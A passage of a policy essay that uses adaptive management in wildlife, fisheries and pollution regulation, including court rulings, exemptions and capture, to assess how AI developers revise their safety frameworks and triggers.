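In 2007 Walters blamed three problems: too little money for monitoring, decision-makers who would not admit uncertainty, and too few people willing to do the hard work of leading a complex project. In *Understanding and overcoming obstacles in adaptive management*, Månsson, Eriksson and colleagues reviewed 65 papers on wildlife and came to a similar view. Of the obstacles with empirical support, 73% were problems in the management process itself, such as vague goals and untrained staff. Another 14% came from laws and institutions, and only 13%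 from the ecosystem.

Some of those people were behaving sensibly from their own point of view. An official who starts a large experiment faces complaints at once and may be embarrassed by the result, while one who waits can say that more research is needed, and the problem may disappear or pass to a successor. Walters found that agency staff also feared looking weak if they admitted they did not know which policy was best. Scientists faced the risk that a direct experiment might show their detailed research was unnecessary.

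Detailed modelling gave everyone a respectable reason to delay. Walters objected that several models can fit the historical record equally well and still predict very different results from a new policy. Lake trout in the Great Lakes, for example, collapsed as fishing increased and a parasite, the sea lamprey, invaded at about the same time. Because the two causes changed together, separating their effects requires a deliberate change in one of them rather than a more elaborate model.

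Managers sometimes paid for a big change and still learned little. On the Columbia River, dam operators released extra water in spring to help young salmon reach the sea, at a cost of more than $40 million a year in lost electricity. They did not vary the releases in a planned way from year to year, so nobody could separate their effect from the effects of changes in hatcheries and the ocean. Walters thought that managers would have learned more, at lower cost, by alternating between extra and normal releases.

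Businesses can also misjudge the cost of an experiment. Power plants on the Hudson River killed young fish by drawing in cooling water. Their owners could have tested how much this mattered by refuelling the plants at the same time, at a cost of several million dollars a year. Environmental groups wanted cooling towers, which could have cost $1 billion. By Walters's reasoning, even a 10% chance of having to build the towers was an expected cost of $100 million, which would have paid for many years of testing. But nobody could tell the owners the true odds, so they could easily assume they would win.

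Money also helps explain why adaptive management worked better for ducks than for most wildlife. Richardson and colleagues found more complete adaptive management where people harvest a valuable resource. Duck hunters and tuna companies want there to be ducks and tuna in twenty years, so they have a reason to support counting them. Preventing a biological attack has no similar group of customers, so monitoring for that risk is likely to depend on public money or legal duties.

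Other conflicts are about values, and experiments can't settle those. On the Kootenai River, which flows between Canada and the United States, a dam created cold, steady water that suits a popular trout fishery, but endangered sturgeon need spring floods. Walters feared that officials would compromise on a small flood that would hurt the trout without helping the sturgeon. More evidence could show how big the flood must be, but someone would still have to choose between the trout and the sturgeon.

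Strict laws can create a different problem. Minimum standards that can only be tightened may remain in force after the danger they were meant to prevent has passed. Månsson and colleagues describe how legal protection rescued Europe's barnacle goose, which became the most abundant goose on the continent. The law still protected it, so managers could not set a goal of reducing its numbers, even though hunters could shoot much rarer species.

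### What the courts would not accept

An agency can avoid a commitment by promising to adapt. If it has to show that a project will not wipe out a species, for example, it may say that it will watch the species and respond if necessary. In *Adaptive Management in the Courts* (2010), the legal scholars J. B. Ruhl and Robert Fischman called the usual result "a/m-lite", which was closer to improvised contingency planning than to the planned learning that Holling and Walters had described.

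One of the clearest examples concerns the delta smelt, a small fish that lives only in the estuary of California's Sacramento and San Joaquin rivers. Pumps take water from the estuary for farms and cities. In 2005 the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service, the same agency that runs the duck programme, concluded that the pumping would not jeopardise the smelt's survival. It relied partly on an adaptive plan with a list of warning signs. If one appeared, a group of biologists would meet and could recommend a change in pumping to a team of managers. The managers could accept the recommendation, change it or do nothing.

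In *NRDC v. Kempthorne* (2007), a federal court rejected the agency's conclusion. Judge Oliver Wanger accepted that officials could use adaptive management, but the Endangered Species Act required reasonable certainty that protective measures would happen. This plan had no definite, enforceable standard for action, and guaranteed only a meeting if its warning signs appeared. Later that year the judge ordered temporary limits on the pumping. The ruling forced the agency to write a new opinion but did not save the fish, and surveys in recent years have found almost none in the wild.

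Fischman and Ruhl (2016), in *Judging Adaptive Management Practices of U.S. Agencies*, examined the federal court opinions published up to the start of 2015. The plans that judges criticised tended to lack clear objectives and procedures, monitoring thresholds, or defined responses to crossing a threshold. An agency can omit any of these and still call its plan adaptive.

Courts have limited power to fix this. American judges usually defer to an agency's scientific judgement, and they can find that a plan falls short only if a statute requires a particular result. The Endangered Species Act set such a requirement for the smelt. California's AI law, by contrast, requires a developer to publish and follow a framework but doesn't specify how safe its models must be. A judge could enforce a definite promise in that framework, but would have little basis for rejecting a vague one.

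A legal duty to adapt is not enough either. Walters, commenting in *New Paper Shows Participatory Adaptive Management Leads to Environmental Learning Outcomes*, gives the example of California's Marine Life Protection Act. The Act required an adaptive approach to marine protected areas, and many local groups helped choose the sites. But few showed much interest in the monitoring that would reveal which sites were doing any good.

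### Triggers

One remedy is to agree on the response before the evidence arrives. Martin Nie and Courtney Schultz's *Decision-Making Triggers in Adaptive Management* (2012) defines triggers as commitments, negotiated in advance, that specify what an agency will do and when, depending on monitoring results. The public can check whether the agency has kept these commitments, and a court can enforce them. Officials also don't have to argue for a costly measure just when the affected industry is fighting it hardest.

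Nie and Schultz examined three American plans that used triggers. The plans covered salmon in the Columbia River, oil and gas drilling on public land, and the habitat of a protected species. None included all the main parts of adaptive management, such as experimental controls and feedback planned in advance. How enforceable the triggers were depended on which laws applied and how precisely the agency had written the triggers.

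Suppose an AI developer has said that outside testers should need at least 50 hours to get round its filter against biological weapons, and they do it in 30. The table shows three ways to write the trigger.

| Design | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
| A meeting, as for the smelt | Convene a panel, which may recommend a change |
| A fixed action | Within seven days, limit detailed biology answers to vetted users until the filter passes again |
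| A fixed set of options, as for ducks | Adopt whichever of four levels of restriction the agreed formula selects |

The first design lets the developer keep the faulty filter without breaking its commitment. The second is easy to check, but the action may be too harsh for a minor flaw or too mild for a serious one. The third can fit the response to the evidence, but people have to agree on the formula and make sure its inputs are reported honestly.

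A trigger that depends on confirmed harm will also come too late to prevent that harm. If a trigger depends on a single test, the developer may improve its score on that test without improving the safeguard. The tuna procedure offers a partial answer, because its scientists check every year whether conditions still resemble those in which they tested the formula. A framework could similarly require an AI developer to reconsider a trigger when a model gains an ability that the original tests did not cover.

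### What carries over to AI

For some safeguards, adaptive management should work better in AI than in ecology. Duck managers get about one useful count a year, or about thirty since 1995. A developer can test a filter thousands of times in a day and reverse a bad setting within minutes. It could give different versions of the filter to randomly chosen groups of testers and record beforehand how long it expects each version to withstand their attacks. The results would soon show which of its beliefs about attackers were wrong.

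Developers would have to avoid changing everything at once. If a company releases a new model, a new filter and new account checks in the same week, and attacks then fall, it can't tell which change was responsible, as with the lake trout. Staggering the changes, or holding one back from a random share of low-risk users, would show which of them worked. Competition makes such delays expensive, though far less expensive than a halt.

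Ecologists also have the advantage that mallards change little from one decade to the next. The duck programme assumes in its calculations that a given type of season will produce about the same kill rate for roughly a hundred years. AI developers replace their models within months, and a new model may respond differently to the same safeguard. Månsson and colleagues warn that step-by-step learning may be too slow even for rapidly changing ecosystems. In AI, even recent evidence will often be about a model that has since been replaced, so each trigger needs a rule for what happens until the new model has been tested. The cautious choice would be to keep the strictest safeguard in force until then.

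The hardest problem is that the most informative experiment is too dangerous to run. Managers can allow more duck hunting and cut back if duck populations fall, but an AI developer can't remove its safeguards against biological misuse for a year to see whether anyone starts an epidemic. Walters considered irreversible treatments the worst case for adaptive management and advised managers to look for similar treatments that can be reversed. AI developers already do something like this when they have novices attempt harmless laboratory work with a model's help.

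Such substitutes can mislead. In the 1970s, Walters and a colleague proposed reducing fishing across the whole of Canada's Fraser River to see whether its sockeye salmon would recover. Government biologists preferred a cheaper trial at one or a few spawning sites. Walters objected that salmon might return to their abandoned spawning grounds only once the whole population had grown, which a small trial could not show. The recovery of pink salmon on the same river supported his concern. A few thousand had reached one upstream tributary in the early 1950s, and by the late 1980s several million were returning to the upper river.

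A small AI trial could likewise miss problems that appear only at a larger scale. Ten agents may behave well in a sealed test even if ten thousand working together with access to real systems would not. Developers can enlarge the trial in stages, as long as they can stop it and undo the damage at each stage. When they can no longer do both, adaptive management offers no safe experiment, and Walters advised avoiding the irreversible step.

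## How do revisions get captured, weakened or gamed?

Many adaptive plans failed because nobody ran the experiment. Other environmental rules failed because officials repeatedly revised them in favour of the people the rules were supposed to restrain. This is capture, and it can happen without bribery or bad faith. A farmer who may lose a crop has good reason to turn up when officials discuss banning a pesticide, while the millions of people who would each benefit slightly from the ban usually stay at home.

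A rule that is open to revision may be easier to capture than a fixed one, because every review gives well-connected companies another chance to influence it. In *Making Regulation Evolve*, a legal study of American wildlife permits, Camacho takes this worry seriously but argues that insiders can bend fixed rules too. Camacho proposes letting outsiders see how an agency makes its revisions and take part in them.

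### Exemptions for strawberry growers

Methyl bromide kills pests in the soil of strawberry and tomato fields, but it destroys ozone. In 1997 the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed to phase it out in industrial countries by 2005, except for "critical uses". According to *A Bit of Good News for the Ozone Layer*, by the American environmental group NRDC, governments expected these exemptions to be tiny. Growers in Europe and Australia quickly reduced their use of the pesticide. The big exception was the United States, which had led the push for the 2005 date.

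According to EPA's *Critical Use Exemption Information*, a government could nominate a use of methyl bromide as critical if it determined that losing the chemical would significantly disrupt the market and that growers had no feasible alternative. The other parties then decided how much to allow. EPA's *2010 Critical Use Exemption Nominations from the Phaseout of Methyl Bromide* gives the US figures as a share of US consumption in 1991, about 25,500 tonnes. The table converts them to tonnes and shows how much of each request the parties accepted.

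| Year | Amount the parties allowed | Part of the US request they accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | About 9,400 tonnes | 95% |
| 2006 | About 8,200 tonnes | 91% |
| 2007 | About 6,600 tonnes | 90% |
| 2008 | About 5,400 tonnes | 91% |
| 2009 | About 4,300 tonnes | 86% |

In the first year of the supposed ban, American growers could therefore use more than a third of what the country had consumed in 1991. Companies still had 12,994 tonnes in storage at the end of 2004, according to EPA's *Methyl Bromide*. That was more than the 2005 exemption, so growers were unlikely to run out at once, although its owners might have wanted to sell it to other users.

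The treaty's expert committees had worked well for CFCs partly because many companies that used them were willing to try substitutes, but methyl bromide's users wanted to keep it. Morrissey (2006) told Congress in *Methyl Bromide and Stratospheric Ozone Depletion* that American agribusinesses sought the exemptions, while some other parties and environmental groups resisted them.

The exemptions did shrink, and the large ones eventually ended. The procedure probably helped, because each exemption covered a stated amount for a single year and needed other countries' agreement. Even so, the treaty's experts were still assessing requests nearly twenty years after the ban (Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues*, 2024).

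Google DeepMind's framework has a similar exemption, which lets the company skip its own recommended level of security if it judges its existing security adequate. In both cases, whoever wants the exemption is the first to judge whether it applies. But no outsider has to approve Google DeepMind's decision, and its exemption has no expiry date, so it is less likely to shrink.

### A deadline that moved by twelve years

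The EU's Water Framework Directive, adopted in 2000, required governments to bring Europe's rivers, lakes, coastal waters and groundwater to good status by 2015. EU Reporter notes that they could postpone this to 2027 under certain conditions. Postponement became normal, and in 2023 more than half of Europe's waters were not in good status and had some kind of exemption, such as a later deadline, according to the European Environmental Bureau, a federation of environmental groups (EEB, 2023).

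The European Environment Agency's *Ecological status of surface waters* reports that only 39.6% of the EU's surface waters had good ecological status in 2021, and that their condition was still declining. Hodgson (2024) gives the agency's figure for lakes and rivers alone as 37%, so almost two-thirds of them would have to improve by 2027.

Some delays are reasonable. A lake can stay polluted for decades after a town stops discharging sewage into it, because the mud at the bottom keeps releasing what it has absorbed. But readers can't tell from the share of waters in good status whether a government is waiting for such a lake to recover or never built the sewage works.

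EEB expected governments to have very little scope for excuses after 2027, but they may have more than it hoped. In 2026 the European Commission issued guidance, available on EUR-Lex, under which governments can still extend the deadline beyond 2027 if natural conditions justify it. The guidance also covers two new provisions that let governments authorise projects, including mines, that may make a body of water worse. In Surfrider Europe's *EU strikes deal on water pollution, but existing protections pay the price*, a WWF policy officer accused industry lobbies of pressing for still more exemptions. Campaigners are a party to this dispute, but the deadline has not become firmer as it approached.

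Anthropic's postponed plan for a secure research environment is only a weak parallel to the case of Europe's rivers, because the company moved the date once and then broadly met the new one. The parallel would be much stronger if the company postponed the same goal a second or third time.

### Ministers who outbid their scientists

Each year, scientists at the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea recommend how much of each fish stock Europe's fleets can safely catch. Ministers then set the legal limits in three days of private negotiation. *Landing the blame* (Carpenter, Kleinjans and colleagues, 2016) compared the advice with the limits for the roughly 1,500 decisions from 2001 to 2015 where both figures existed, counting any limit at or below the advice as an excess of zero.

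On average, ministers set limits 20% above the scientific advice, or about 471,000 extra tonnes a year. The excess fell from 33% in 2001 to 7% in 2015, but throughout the period about seven limits in ten exceeded the advice.

The excess was also largest where scientists had recommended the deepest cuts. These were for Spain and Portugal, whose limits exceeded the advice by 37%. Across countries, the size of the recommended change accounted for about 56% of the variation in the excess. John Gummer, a former British fisheries minister, said the arguments were "not about conservation, unless of course you are arguing about another country".

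Progress was uneven after that. For 2016, Ireland's limits were 26% above the advice and Spain's were 24% above, according to LSE's *Progress on overfishing is at risk* (2016). The number of stocks with sustainable limits stayed at 36, although EU law required all stocks to have them by 2020. The New Economics Foundation (2017) blamed the secrecy of the talks, which let ministers ignore the advice without having to answer for it. The tuna commission avoided much of this bargaining by agreeing on its formula before anyone knew what limits it would produce.

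Similarly, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the chief executive can overrule them. The fisheries scientists publish their advice in tonnes, so Carpenter and colleagues could calculate how far decisions departed from it, but nobody outside OpenAI can work out how often the company departs from its group's advice, or by how much.

### "No surprises"

The US Endangered Species Act of 1973 banned people from harming endangered animals, even by damaging the habitat they needed. In 1982 Congress let landowners get permits to harm some animals while building houses or cutting timber, in return for a habitat conservation plan that limited the damage and made up for it elsewhere.

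Landowners at first showed little interest in habitat conservation plans, and the government approved only 14 in about a decade. In 1994 it adopted a "no surprises" policy. *Lessons From Areawide, Multiagency Habitat Conservation Plans in California* (Camacho, Taylor and Kelly, 2016) explains that the government promised not to ask landowners for more land, water or money if something unforeseen happened. The government approved about 300 plans during the Clinton administration, and the total had reached at least 705 by the end of 2015.

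Suppose a developer sets aside 100 acres for a rare bird, and ten years later biologists discover that the bird needs 150. If the plan did not provide for this, the developer owes nothing more. The government has to find the other 50 acres, which may cost far more now that there are houses next door. A critic quoted in High Country News' *I've never seen a good HCP* doubted that Congress would ever provide the money.

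There was a serious argument for the policy, because under the strict ban some landowners destroyed habitat before anyone could find a protected animal there. A plan with a predictable cost could save more animals than a ban that nobody enforced. The legal scholar J. B. Ruhl has argued that "no surprises" only determines who pays for new knowledge, so a government with enough money could still adapt.

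But the policy also gave landowners a reason to avoid acquiring that knowledge. They had to respond only to changes listed in their plans, which they largely wrote themselves, so a short list saved them money. Research could cost them money by showing that a listed change had occurred.

OpenAI's clause about careless rivals is similarly one-sided. OpenAI can use a rival's weak safeguards to justify reducing its own, but it doesn't have to improve them when a rival's are strong. The parallel is limited, because no government has promised AI developers that it will never ask for more. A law that protected developers from new demands as long as they followed today's frameworks would be a much closer parallel.

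### Monitoring that cannot show failure

In 1999, scientists examined 43 habitat plans in detail. Camacho reports how many had the parts they would need to learn anything.

| Feature | Plans that had it, out of 43 |
|---|---|
| A clear programme for monitoring the plan's effects | 22 |
| Some way to correct the plan as new information arrived | 15 |
| Monitoring good enough to judge whether the plan worked | 7 |

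The plans were also less likely to discuss adaptive management when the scientists judged the original data inadequate, which is when it was most needed. Only 45% of those cases included such a discussion, compared with 77% of cases with adequate data. A newspaper investigation of 88 later plans found that just 24 had any criteria for deciding whether their protections were working.

The government had little capacity to fill the gaps. It spent about $2 million a year on monitoring and implementing several hundred plans, or a few thousand dollars per plan, and field staff spent 2% of their time on monitoring. In Washington state, one official oversaw eleven plans covering nearly 2.2 million acres. By 2006 the government's database covered more than 450 plans and had no record of a revoked permit. Revocation was a weak threat because most of the damage happened early, and a developer who has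 finished building no longer needs the permit.

A plan's funding can fall short even when the plan provides for it. A large plan in Western Riverside County, in southern California, relied partly on fees from developers. When the recession began in 2008, developers built fewer houses and paid less in fees, Camacho and colleagues report. The land still needed for the plan eventually doubled in price. Courts have struck down at least two other plans for inadequate funding, but they can do little when a recession cuts a plan's funding after approval.

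Even the plan that Congress used as its model fell short. In the early 1980s, developers and environmentalists agreed to protect rare butterflies on San Bruno Mountain, near San Francisco. McClure's *Pioneer conservation plan falls short* reports that more than twenty years later, the new habitat they promised had not appeared.

In *Can Regulation Evolve?*, Camacho (2007) concluded that the agencies had never seriously treated the programme as an experiment. They had revised its rules, most importantly by adding "no surprises", without systematically studying how existing plans had performed.

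AI developers resemble these agencies more in being vague than in lacking money. OpenAI spent heavily on monitoring Astra, but its framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk without specifying what result would show that they were insufficient. Even excellent monitoring may therefore never force a change.

### Four tests for a revision

The same revision can be an honest correction or a concession, and its author will call it a correction either way. Four questions help to tell which it is.

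1. **Did the evidence come before the pressure?** Growers who are about to lose a pesticide will look hard for proof that they need it. Evidence is more convincing if someone recorded it before the rule became expensive, and if it supports the particular change that followed.
2. **Did independent experts agree?** They must have seen the important evidence and have nothing to gain from the change. Europe's fisheries ministers failed this test about seven times in ten.
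3. **Do revisions ever tighten?** It is best to follow one duty through every version, because a company can add ten small duties while it removes a large one. The methyl bromide exemptions pass this test, since they shrank every year from 2005 to 2009.
4. **Was the old standard about to bind?** A standard binds when it forces someone to do something they would rather not do. Spain and Portugal got the most generous limits, relative to the advice, when they faced the deepest cuts.

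Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its promise to pause gives mixed results.

| Test | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence before pressure | Biology tests had already become ambiguous, but this did not show that pausing was a mistake | Unclear |
| Independent agreement | Outside readers disagreed about the change after Anthropic published it | Not passed |
| Tightening | Anthropic added duties elsewhere, but loosened this one in both version 2.0 and version 3.0 | Failed |
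| Old standard about to bind | Not immediately, but Anthropic met its revised threshold for AI research nine months later | Probably failed |

On these tests the revision looks more like weakening than learning, but that doesn't prove it was wrong. Anthropic may have been right that a pause by one company would achieve little, and its later voluntary pauses are evidence that it wasn't only trying to avoid stopping.

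An honest correction can easily fail the tests. People tend to examine a rule closely only when they are about to be bound by it, so they find its real mistakes just when changing it looks most suspicious. A company whose first draft was far too strict will also have a record that shows only loosening.

Failing one test doesn't prove that a revision is a concession. Suppose, for illustration, that 30 of every 100 revisions are concessions and 70 are honest corrections, and that the old standard was about to bind in 80% of the concessions and 40% of the corrections. Then 24 concessions and 28 honest corrections would fail the fourth test, so a revision that failed it would still be slightly more likely to be honest. Failing several tests is stronger evidence of a concession, but not as strong as it seems, because one approaching deadline can cause more than one failure.

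Companies could also game the tests, either by tightening an easy duty every year to build up a good record or by hiring experts whose views they already know. If somebody else chooses the experts, the second test is the hardest to game, but a field as small as AI evaluation may have few experts to choose from.

A revision can also be justified when officials adopt it and go wrong afterwards. When Congress relaxed the Endangered Species Act in 1982, there was already evidence that the Act's strict ban was failing on private land, and some environmentalists agreed with landowners that it needed to change. Most of the harm came later, as the agencies let applicants write their own plans, monitor themselves and refuse to pay for unforeseen problems.
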